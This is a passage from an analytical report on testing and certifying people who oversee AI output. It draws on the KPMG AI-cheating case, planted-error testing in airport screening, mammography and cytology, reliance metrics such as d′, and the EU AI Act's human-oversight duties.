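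Audit fees also rose at the punished firms, which Guo takes as a sign that auditors were doing more work, although the firms may also have wanted to recover the cost of the reforms. If auditors did find more problems because they worked harder, the improvement came from effort and fear of the regulator. The results give no evidence that it came from what the training taught.

### AI and the unsupervised test

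AI lets accountants cheat on tests without getting answers from a colleague, and KPMG Australia has already caught a partner using it on a test about AI. The partner, a registered company auditor, took the firm's compulsory AI training in July 2025. The course recommended downloading a reference manual, and the partner uploaded it to an AI tool to answer a question, according to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. The firm's monitoring software detected this in August. KPMG fined the partner A$10,000 and required them to retake the test, The Irish Times reported in *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test*.

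The case became public in February 2026, along with 27 others at the firm since July. The other 27 all involved staff at manager level or below (Accounting Times, *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine*). The 28 are roughly 0.3% of KPMG Australia's 10,000 or so employees, compared with the 12% it disciplined for sharing answers. This doesn't show that cheating has become rare, because the earlier figure covers about four years and followed interviews with 1,172 people, while the new one covers about seven months and only includes people the firm caught. Emails between colleagues leave evidence in two accounts, but an employee who photographs a question with a personal phone may leave none on the firm's systems.

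Australia's corporate regulator was also slow to learn of the cases. Audit firms don't have to tell it about such misconduct, because the duty to report falls on the individual, who must tell a professional body. The regulator had received no formal report from KPMG before journalists revealed some of the cases in December 2025, according to Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training*. The partner did report the breach to the professional body, which opened an investigation.

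A simple example shows how AI affects the value of passing the test. Suppose 100 accountants enrol in a course. Of the 70 who study the material, 90% pass. Of the 30 who skip it, 10% pass.

| What the 30 who skipped the material do | Passes among those who studied | Passes among those who skipped | Share of passes earned by studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None use AI | 63 | 3 | 95% |
| Half use AI | 63 | 15 | 81% |
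| All use AI | 63 | 27 | 70% |

The example assumes that AI passes 90% of the time, which is a low estimate for current models answering multiple-choice questions about a text they have been given. In the last row, 70% of the people who pass have studied, the same share as before the test, so the certificate no longer gives a regulator any information about whether its holder studied. In practice the result could be worse, because more people will skip the material once they know they can pass without it.

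The American standards for accountants' courses are vulnerable to this problem because they don't require anyone to watch a person take the test at the end of a self-study course, and an AI agent that can operate a web browser could respond to the attendance prompts in group courses.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, decided in late 2025 to scrap remote tests because its safeguards could not keep up with cheating methods, The Irish Times reports. KPMG Australia has introduced technology that blocks access to AI during tests. Supervised exams would make a pass informative again, but they cost more than online quizzes, and regulators would have to decide whether an hour of continuing education justifies the expense.

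For training on AI, blocking the software is also a strange way to test the skill. The partner will have AI at work, where using it to find a rule in a long manual may be sensible. The important skill is noticing when the AI's answer is wrong. A test could provide AI answers, some of them false, and ask which ones to reject. This would measure that skill, though the test would still need supervision because copying from another AI might help.

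### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Clients care whether a firm's work is sound when it reaches them, and training hours and test scores are only indirect measures of that. Deloitte Australia, whose business includes checking other people's figures, gave the Australian government a report that turned out to contain fabricated references, and agreed to refund part of its fee. LatestLY's *KPMG AI Cheating* describes the report as AI-generated. The report was not an audit of a company's accounts, so it doesn't show how often auditors miss AI errors.

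Any review the report went through failed at one of the easiest checks, since a junior employee can find out whether a source exists by searching for its title. Most likely, nobody looked up the references, or each person who handled the report assumed someone else had. Adding reviewers can make the second problem worse, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already seen a document may read it less carefully.

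In *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, Germer (2026) argues that large firms' recent failures to control AI hallucinations strengthen concerns about using AI in auditing. The warning is reasonable, but a few publicized cases can't establish how often review fails, because errors that reviewers catch don't make the news. The studies of training hours can't establish this either. Their data come mostly or entirely from before generative AI, and discretionary accruals don't measure whether an auditor accepted a wrong answer from software.

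Researchers could test whether AI training helps by randomly assigning some auditors to a course and then giving all the auditors the same AI-prepared working papers, some of which contain errors.

Commercial pressure may matter as much as training. KPMG has pressed its own auditor to pass on the savings from AI, according to a headline in The Irish Times. If clients expect AI to make audits cheaper, firms will have to do them in fewer hours, and they could cut the time spent checking the software's output.

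## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors give direct evidence of whether a reviewer catches mistakes, while training hours and quiz scores give only indirect evidence. The Lahore researchers planted errors for one experiment, but some employers and regulators do something similar routinely. Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images, and health authorities give mammogram readers and cervical-cell screeners sets of cases with known answers.

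### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Real bombs are so rare that airports can't judge baggage screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The altered image appears during the screener's normal work, and she gets feedback on whether she caught the threat. The software also tracks her hit rate.

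*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must take remedial training and pass a test on interpreting X-ray images before she can screen bags again. Unlike a typical continuing education mandate, which sends everyone on a course and never measures their work, this system measures the work first and requires more than attendance.

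Screeners who catch more projected threats also do better on the test that certifies them. That is reassuring, but both scores come from prepared images, so the link doesn't prove that high scorers would catch a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate the realism of 600 projected images. About 34% looked unrealistic, either because the software had placed the threat badly (through the heel of a shoe, for example) or because no terrorist would hide it there (a gun lying on top of a small purse, for example). The figure was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag or suitcase.

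Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so they inflate the hit rate, but not by much. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats on average. Even if they caught every unrealistic one, they still caught about 82% of the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores are still good for comparing screeners, but less good for estimating how many real threats would get through.

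Projection may also improve detection. People who search for something rare become less inclined to report it, and fake threats make threats more common. Feedback may help too, but Riz à Porta and colleagues infer this from research on motivation and mental performance. They don't cite a comparison of airports with and without the system.

Because the planted threats appear throughout a shift, they can also show when attention slips. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research organisation, describes a study of projection data in which the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. A course certificate or annual examination could not detect this decline. A law firm with similar data could work out how many AI-drafted citations a person can check before needing a break.

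The standard's main weakness is that it uses only the hit rate. A screener could meet it by stopping more bags, which would lengthen queues. Airports could easily correct for this. Nearly all real bags are harmless, so the share of them that a screener stops is a good estimate of her false-alarm rate.

### Test sets for mammogram readers

The UK requires everyone who reads mammograms for its breast-screening programme to take part in an external test scheme. The main one is PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which has run for more than 30 years. Twice a year, readers get 60 difficult cases, some with cancer and some without, and decide which women they would recall for more tests. The organisers use cancers confirmed by biopsy, and accept a case as normal only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal. As soon as readers finish the set, they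 see the right answers with comments from an expert panel, and they later see how they compare with other readers.

PERFORMS compares readers with their peers instead of setting a fixed pass mark. It flags a reader as an outlier if her cancer detection, or her overall ability to tell cancer from normal tissue, is more than one and a half times the interquartile range below the 25th percentile. For example, if the middle half of readers found between 80% and 90% of the cancers, the range would be 10 points and the cut-off would be 65%. This relative standard adjusts when a test set is unusually hard. But if every reader got worse at the same time, perhaps because they had all come to depend on the same software, the scheme might flag nobody.

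When a reader's result is an outlier, the organisers tell her and the regional quality office, and she may then have her work reviewed or get more training. England's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* provides for individual tuition at national training centres for radiologists with a specific problem. The programme is also expected to compare test results with readers' real-life records every year.

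New readers score lower than experienced readers in the scheme. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, found that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 experienced readers detected 86%. A useful test must show this difference, but the difference doesn't establish that the scores predict how well an experienced reader will do at work.

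England keeps records of readers' real-life performance, which can be compared with their test scores. Among 452 readers, those with higher test scores tended to find more cancers in practice between 2013 and 2016, but the correlation was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.15 for how often they recalled women and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. Correlations this low mean that a test score is a weak predictor of any one reader's performance in practice.

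The scores look more useful for finding weak readers. The 56 readers whom PERFORMS had flagged at least once detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real life, and the others detected 7.9, although the two groups recalled women about equally often. For a reader who sees 5,000 women a year, that is a difference of three or four cancers. A second reader checks each mammogram and would catch some of the cancers the first reader missed. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern. Readers who detected many cancers in practice were better at telling cancer from normal tissue on the test than readers who detected few and recalled too many healthy women.

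The correlations may also understate how good the test is, because chance affects readers' real-life records and even a perfect test couldn't predict it. A reader with the study's minimum caseload of 4,500 women over three years would find about 35 cancers, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by six.

This noise is also the best argument for having a test. Lung screening has the same problem, since only 1% to 1.5% of scans show cancer. In *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists from a company that reads about 85% of England's lung-screening scans point out that identifying a weak reader from detection rates would take years, and patients could suffer considerable harm in the meantime. England therefore requires lung readers to take an annual test modelled on PERFORMS. The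 screening programme monitors mild outliers at the next round, while severe outliers may have to resit the test and discuss their results with the radiologist in charge.

There is less evidence that taking the tests makes anyone better. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to teach readers which features don't need a recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, compared 317 readers' results on the regular sets before and after the optional one, and found that they recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. That is an improvement only if they still caught the cancers. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the optional set, so it's hard to know what caused the change.

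*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers from before their first test set to afterwards. Readers who caught more of the test's cancers improved more in real-life detection (a correlation of 0.69), as did those who wrongly recalled more of its normal cases. Perhaps some readers became more willing to recall women, which would raise detection without a gain in skill.

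Australia's version of the scheme gives radiologists continuing education credit for completing a 60-case set, which takes about two hours. *Radiologist Self-training* cites research in which regular annual practice raised diagnostic performance by up to 30%. That is the best result rather than the typical one, and some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test. Still, a regulator learns far more from a radiologist's two hours reading cases with known answers than from two hours in a lecture.

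### The ten-slide test in cervical cytology

US proficiency testing in cervical cytology shows the problems that can arise when a short test has serious consequences. Congress passed the law behind it in 1988, but only one state had introduced such a test before a national programme began in 2005. Every year, the people who examine Pap tests under a microscope must classify ten slides. They include cytotechnologists, who screen patients' slides first, and pathologists, who make the final interpretation.

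Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, reproduce the scoring. A pathologist earns these points for each slide:

| Correct answer | Answers "unsatisfactory" | Answers "negative" | Answers "low-grade" | Answers "high-grade or cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory slide | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
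| Low-grade lesion | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| High-grade lesion or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

The pass mark is 90. A pathologist who calls one high-grade slide negative can score at most 85, so she fails. If she instead calls one negative slide high-grade and gets everything else right, she scores 90 and passes. The scoring penalizes a missed cancer more than a false alarm, which seems right for a screening test. A pathologist who calls every slide high-grade would still fail, scoring 30 on a set with two high-grade, two low-grade, five negative and one unsatisfactory slide.

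Under the federal regulations, a person who fails the test must take it again. After a second failure, she needs remedial training, and someone else must re-examine her slides until she passes a 20-slide test. If she fails that too, she must stop examining Pap tests until she has completed 35 hours of continuing education and passed another test. As at the airport, the coursework follows a failed test, and the person must then show that it worked.

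Birdsong and colleagues wrote for a consortium of professional bodies whose members have to take the test, so they had a reason to criticise it. Their main objection is still a good one. A slide isn't fair just because three pathologists agreed on its answer. In an earlier workshop, examinees gave the official answer 67% of the time for one low-grade slide, and 92% and 94% of the time for two others, so anyone given the first slide faced a harder test. In a separate programme, three experts had agreed on each high-grade slide and a biopsy had confirmed the lesion, but between 9% and 18% of the slides still failed a trial run with working professionals, depending on how the laboratory had prepared them.

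The proposal to score a missed high-grade lesion as 0 instead of −5 is less convincing, because a person could miss a cancer, get the other nine answers right, and pass with 90 points.

Ten slides are also too few to separate good cytotechnologists from poor ones reliably. If two of the slides are high-grade, a good cytotechnologist who recognises 97% of such slides as abnormal has a 6% chance of missing at least one and failing. Over ten annual tests, her chance of failing at least once for this reason is nearly 50%. A poor one who recognises only 80% has a 64% chance of recognising both. Most of the good ones who fail will pass a retest, but the poor ones who pass aren't tested again until the following year.

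The test took so long to introduce partly because of doubt about whether scores reflect competence, and Birdsong and colleagues cite no study showing that it predicts or improves everyday accuracy. The case for it is therefore weaker than the case for PERFORMS.

Laboratories can also measure misses within routine work. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a Montreal hospital where staff gave 51,792 Pap tests a quick look of 45 to 90 seconds each, in addition to the normal full examination. When staff find an abnormality in the quick look that was missed in the full examination, the laboratory has found a real error and knows who made it. This method needs no artificial cases, but it can't count errors that both people miss.

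### Separating skill from suspicion

Discrimination, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure of skill:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 10% into −1.28. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12.

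| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Reviewer B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| Reviewer C | 90% | 20% | 2.12 |
| Average mammogram reader on PERFORMS | 90% | 24% | 1.99 |

Reviewers A and B catch the same share of errors, but B is less skilled because she also rejects three times as much good work. A and C are equally skilled and differ only in how suspicious they are. A hospital might prefer C, since a missed tumour is worse than an extra scan, while a firm checking routine letters might prefer A. A regulator therefore has to look at both d′ and the two rates used to calculate it. The last row uses figures from Radiology Business, a trade publication, which reports that an AI system did about as well as the average of 552 human readers on the same 120 cases. The AI's hit rate of 91% and false-alarm rate of 23% give a d′ of 2.08.

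The formula for d′ assumes that a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for both right and wrong outputs, and that the two curves are equally wide. This is rarely exactly true, so small differences in d′ between reviewers with very different levels of suspicion don't mean much.

A test made only of errors can't measure how well a reviewer tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. Someone who rejects all 20 outputs in such a test gets a perfect score without reading any of them. If the examiner adds 20 correct outputs, rejecting everything produces 20 false alarms and a score of 50%. The statistic d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, is zero whenever a reviewer rejects correct and incorrect outputs equally often, whether she rejects a tenth of them or nearly all.

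### How many errors a test needs

A lawyer who catches 17 of 20 planted errors scores 85%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 62% to 97%. At the low end she misses more than a third of errors, and at the high end about one in 33. A 20-error test is therefore too short to show that a reviewer is good, though it can identify a very bad one.

Certifying a low miss rate takes many more planted errors. If a reviewer misses 5% of errors, her chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59, so an examiner who wants 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% has to see her catch 59 in a row. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 93 errors.

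Such a test would also fail many good reviewers. Someone who misses only 2% of errors would have a 30% chance of catching all 59 and passing. The examiner also needs correct outputs to measure false alarms. If one output in ten contained an error, a test with 59 errors would have 590 outputs, which is several days' work for a lawyer who has to read the cases.

Planting errors in ordinary work, as airports do, spreads this burden over months. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day, with one planted error per 100 outputs, would see 59 planted errors in about 118 working days.

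Testing whether a course works takes far fewer errors per person than deciding someone's licence, because researchers compare group averages. If individuals' true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points, a trial that gives 20 errors each to 100 people who took the course and 100 who didn't has a good chance of detecting a 7-point difference between the groups. A regulator can therefore use a test too short for licensing decisions to judge whether a course is worth requiring.

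### Measuring reliance on AI advice

Researchers who study AI advice have developed their own measures of whether people rely on it appropriately, following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on how to measure this. The most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision. Accuracy can't distinguish a person who recognises good advice from one who follows all advice from a good system. Another common measure, how often people agree with the AI, has the same problem.

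About half of the experiments used two newer measures. The participant first answers alone, then sees the advice and may change her answer. Researchers then look only at cases where she and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her right answer ÷ cases where she was right and the AI was wrong

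If a doctor starts with the wrong diagnosis in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's diagnosis in 15 of them, her relative AI reliance is 75%. If she starts with the right diagnosis in another 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps hers in 6 of them, her relative self-reliance is 60%. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never switches would score the reverse. Both would average 50%, so an average wouldn't distinguish them.

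These measures suit a doctor who can make her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They fit less well when the AI writes the first draft, because a lawyer who receives a finished brief has no earlier answer to keep or abandon. They also leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, which are some of the most dangerous. Requiring people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's also reduces the over-reliance that researchers are trying to measure. The hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′ are better measures of how well people check drafts.

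*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2026 experiment with increasingly rich interfaces, shows why the choice of measure matters. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. All had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a dealer. GPT-5.1 advised them and was right 75% of the time. One group saw only its overall verdict. A second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a third saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw all of these.

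The richest interface raised accuracy by about five points, but d′ was about 0.38 with it and 0.31 with the plainest, a difference chance could easily produce. People had mainly become more willing to agree with the AI. Seeing the separate verdicts made them more likely to accept right advice (74.7% versus 69.8%) and less likely to override wrong advice (35.8% versus 41.9%). Explanations also led people to accept more right advice, but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice.

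The separate verdicts had this effect when they agreed. People seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right just as often when the verdicts conflicted. When the verdicts did conflict, people behaved much as they did without separate verdicts.

All four groups would have been more accurate, at 75%, if they had accepted everything. Their overrides were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. A d′ of 0.3 is very low, perhaps partly because used-car prices are hard to judge. Nobody in the experiment worked without AI, so we can't tell how well these people could have spotted a bad price by themselves.

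It is also unclear how far such results apply to professionals. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices or members of the public. PERFORMS has tested hundreds of working readers on their everyday task, so it provides better evidence about skill at work than most research on AI reliance.

### Planting errors in AI output

The first difficulty in testing people who check AI is that errors may be rare. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test full of them can overstate how well a reviewer does at work. Readers in PERFORMS, a breast-screening test, call back about 37% of the women in the test sets but only 5% in real life. The best solution, which airports use, is to plant errors at a low rate in ordinary work and add up the results over months. The planting probably makes reviewers more alert, which is an advantage while it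 continues, but an employer who stopped after a year couldn't assume that reviewers would still catch the same share of errors.

Planting errors in live work is riskier for a hospital than for an airport, because a planted error that a doctor misses could reach a patient. The software would have to hold back each affected document, reveal the error as soon as the reviewer signed off, and restore the correct text. An employer that couldn't guarantee this should use a separate test set.

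People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. A mammogram reader can recall a woman in a test set without putting a real patient through more tests. During the 2020 lockdown, when the UK had halted breast screening, readers who took a PERFORMS set caught unusually many cancers but also recalled unusually many healthy women. They had become more suspicious, which would have looked like skill in a score based only on detection. Measuring false alarms deals with part of this problem, and unannounced errors deal with more of it, because a reviewer who doesn't know which outputs are planted has to treat them all the same way. Cheating would also be harder than on the accountants' quizzes, because there is no answer key to share.

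Some reviewers would respond to planted errors by running every output through a second AI system. If their employer allows that in daily work, the test should allow it too. Birdsong and colleagues made the same point about the official cytology test, which ignored the computer-assisted screening that many laboratories used, although the law called for testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. They also objected that people had to work alone when they would normally consult a colleague. Testing the whole team would show whether errors reach patients, but a strong member's work would hide a weak member's mistakes, so an employer needs to test both the team and its individual members.

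A harder problem is that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes current AI systems make. A lawyer might catch invented cases like those AI systems produced in 2023 and still miss a real case that doesn't support the argument it's cited for. Examiners can reduce this risk by collecting mistakes from the systems people use and replacing them as the systems change. Mammography already has much of what it needs for this. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, funded by the AI company Lunit, tested an AI system on the same 600 PERFORMS cases that the UK's human readers read. Organisers could show readers the cases such a system gets wrong, along with its answers, and see who disagrees.

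Rechecking real work can then reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. Babar and colleagues' company has another radiologist read a random 5% of the lung scans that its radiologists reported as clear. If 2% of the outputs a reviewer accepts are wrong, rechecking 100 of them will turn up about two errors. Two errors are too few to grade one person, but rechecks across a large firm would show which kinds of mistakes reviewers miss, and the examiner could plant more of those.

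Finally, experts may disagree on the right answer. In *A Deep Learning Model for Cervical Cancer Screening on Liquid-Based Cytology Specimens*, 16 screeners reviewed the same ten slides. They all identified the two slides with abnormal growth as abnormal, but did not all agree that the eight normal slides were normal. A reviewer who "fails" on such a slide may just disagree with the examiner, so a false-alarm rate calculated from disputed cases means very little.

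Examiners can test each item on working professionals and drop it if too few give the official answer. One cytology programme kept a slide only if at least 20 people had classified it and at least 90% had put it in the right broad category. The drawback is that the remaining items are easier than the job. Lawyers can check definitively whether a case exists, but they can reasonably disagree about whether it supports an argument, and AI-assisted filings already commonly misrepresent what cases support. The sensible compromise is to use only clear errors to decide whether someone passes and disputed ones for teaching, where reviewers can compare their reasoning with a panel's without risking their licences.

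## Certifying human overseers of AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires organisations that use certain AI systems to assign competent people to oversee those systems. It doesn't require anyone to test these overseers. The Act is still useful for deciding what a certificate should cover, because it treats competence, training and authority as separate requirements.

### What the AI Act requires

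The Act has separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them at work. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to both and covers almost any workplace with an AI system. According to AESIA's *Article 4*, a set of European Commission answers republished by Spain's AI agency, even staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should learn about risks such as hallucination. A law firm that drafts briefs with a chatbot will usually have no other training duty under the Act, since the stricter rules apply to systems classed as high-risk, such as software for sifting job applications and many medical devices.

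Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The Act doesn't say how to check that a particular person can do them, but each suggests a test:

| Ability in Article 14 | Evidence that a person has it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Her hit rate on planted errors, including unusual ones |
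| Remain aware of automation bias | Her results on the same cases with and without wrong AI advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Questions about what a particular score or marking means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Records of her overrides and what happened to them |
| Stop the system | A drill in which she stops it |

The second ability is worded weakly because it requires only awareness of automation bias. A person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it, as the students in Vicente and Matute's study did when they noticed that the AI made mistakes but copied some of them anyway.

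*Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers are responsible for the oversight tools and deployers for assigning someone to use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, that person must have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Since the article lists competence and training separately, a hospital would struggle to argue that an attendance record proves both. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the hospital decides how many scans each reader reviews in a day.

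The Act sets a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them catches 80% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches pass both checks, but 19% of true ones fail at least one. In practice their mistakes won't be independent, because a face that fools one person is more likely to fool the other. EU or national lawmakers who consider the second check disproportionate can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

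### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules shortly before the deadline. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened Article 4.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
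|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | In force since February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses such as recruitment | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 used to require employers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason for the change is the burden on employers, particularly small ones. An earlier text from the Council of the EU would only have had governments encourage employers to provide AI literacy.

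If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A private hospital that buys scan-reading software in July 2028 could therefore use it indefinitely without meeting Article 26. The exemption also gives the seller a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would reduce errors. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

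The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where EU product law already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. The Commission may limit Article 14 this way, but not Article 26. Makers of medical AI may therefore have fewer duties under the Act to design for oversight, while hospitals keep the full duty to find competent overseers.

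### What counts as evidence of competence

The law requires very little evidence of AI literacy. According to the Commission's answers in AESIA, employers need no certificate, do not have to measure what their staff know, and can simply keep an internal record of training. These answers predate the Omnibus, so they interpret the stronger version of Article 4. Employers are unlikely to need more evidence under the weaker version.

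The same answers are stricter about high-risk systems. Under Article 26, asking staff to read the instructions for use is not enough and "further measures are necessary", but the answers don't specify which measures would be enough. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which its earlier mandate didn't cover. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. Those guidelines won't be binding either.

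Technical standards may help providers more than hospitals. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's listing for a draft European standard on human oversight, dated September 2026. The draft is not specific to any sector and is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, rather than for hospitals that buy a finished product or the radiologists who use it.

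*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for companies that use language models in hiring. It asks how overseers learn to interpret the output, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers can correct a ranking or a CV the software has misread. These are sensible questions, but a company could answer all of them well and still not know how many bad rankings its recruiters catch. It would learn more by testing the recruiters on 50 applications, some of them wrongly ranked, and counting the errors they catch.

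Until the high-risk rules apply, buyers may have to rely on contracts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that if anything determines whether humans can actually serve as a fallback between now and late 2027, it will be contracts. A hospital could make part of the price depend on how well its own radiologists perform with the software in a trial. Unlike a course for the radiologists, this would give the seller a reason to care whether people can spot the software's mistakes.

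### Existing certificates

Anyone can already get a certificate of AI literacy that refers to Article 4. Intelego's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a free programme that offers one, with about 13 hours of courses and an assessment with a pass mark of 80%. The provider says its certificate is not an accredited industry qualification. The site has no user accounts and keeps progress only in the participant's browser, which is good for privacy but means the provider can't check who took the assessment. An employer could reasonably file such a certificate as a record of training under Article 4, but it would be poor evidence of competence under Article 26, which concerns a person's ability to oversee a specific system.

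The AI Act creates no licence for overseers, and US professional regulators have not created one either. Medical boards and most accountancy boards still don't require an AI course, and New Jersey's technology credit for lawyers has no test.

The UK's test-set scheme for mammogram readers is the closest thing to a working model for certifying human overseers of AI, although it assesses how they read images rather than how they supervise software.

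Another question is whom to certify. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. In the studies of doctors given wrong AI advice, experience in the subject usually gave some protection, but there was less evidence that AI training did. A certificate for scan readers should therefore be an addition to a qualification in radiology, because someone who can't recognise a tumour won't notice that the software has missed one, however much they know about neural networks.

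### Four ways to certify an overseer

A regulator could count course hours, set one exam, repeat a test with planted errors, or monitor real decisions. The table gives rough, hypothetical costs for a radiologist who reads 6,000 chest X-rays a year at five minutes each and whose time is worth €100 an hour. The costs exclude the work of setting up each scheme.

| Design | What it proves | Cost per reader | How to game it |
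|---|---|---|---|
| Course, three hours a year | Someone attended | €300 a year | Play the video and do something else |
| One exam with 120 scans | She could find these errors on that day | €1,000 once | Learn the cases from earlier candidates |
| Test with 60 scans, twice a year | She can still find errors of the kinds tested | €1,000 a year | Learn what planted errors look like, or slow down for the test |
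| Second reading of 5% of her scans | How she performs on an ordinary day | €2,500 a year | Influence which scans get a second reading |

A course costs the least but gives the regulator almost no information about competence. It could still be useful for teaching, particularly if it includes practice on errors. A single exam measures the right skill, but its result becomes less relevant as the reader's habits and the software change. Since the exam and the first year of repeated tests cost the same, the exam makes sense mainly as an entry requirement.

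Monitoring comes closest to measuring what patients care about. The main difficulty is finding out who was right, because a second reader can also be wrong and a cancer may not become apparent for years. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, with a minimum of six months. A hospital that keeps them for only six months may have deleted its record of the AI's recommendation by the time it learns that the recommendation was wrong. It should keep the logs until the patient's outcome is known.

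Software can automatically count how often readers override the AI, but a hospital also has to check whether the overrides were correct. If the AI is wrong on 5% of scans, a perfect reader overrides it 5% of the time, and so does a reader who picks one scan in 20 at random. If managers set a target for the override rate, readers can also meet it by changing trivial details.

For high-risk work, the best combination is probably an entry exam, a repeated test and second readings of a small sample, with courses only for people who do badly. A small clinic might not be able to afford its own test, so a national body should assemble the test cases and share the cost. For low-risk uses such as drafting routine letters, even the repeated test would be excessive.

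### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital has 20 radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI software. The software marks possible tumours, and a radiologist looks at the image and the marks before signing the report.

The entry exam has 120 scans. The AI has missed a tumour on 20, marked healthy tissue on 20, and read the other 80 correctly. The exam includes both kinds of error because a radiologist may be good at dismissing false marks but bad at finding tumours the AI missed. Radiologists take the exam on the hospital's normal viewing software and in the normal time. To pass, they might have to catch 80% of the errors of each kind and reject no more than 15% of the correct outputs. These thresholds are partly arbitrary, and the hospital should adjust them once it knows how well its radiologists read similar scans without AI.

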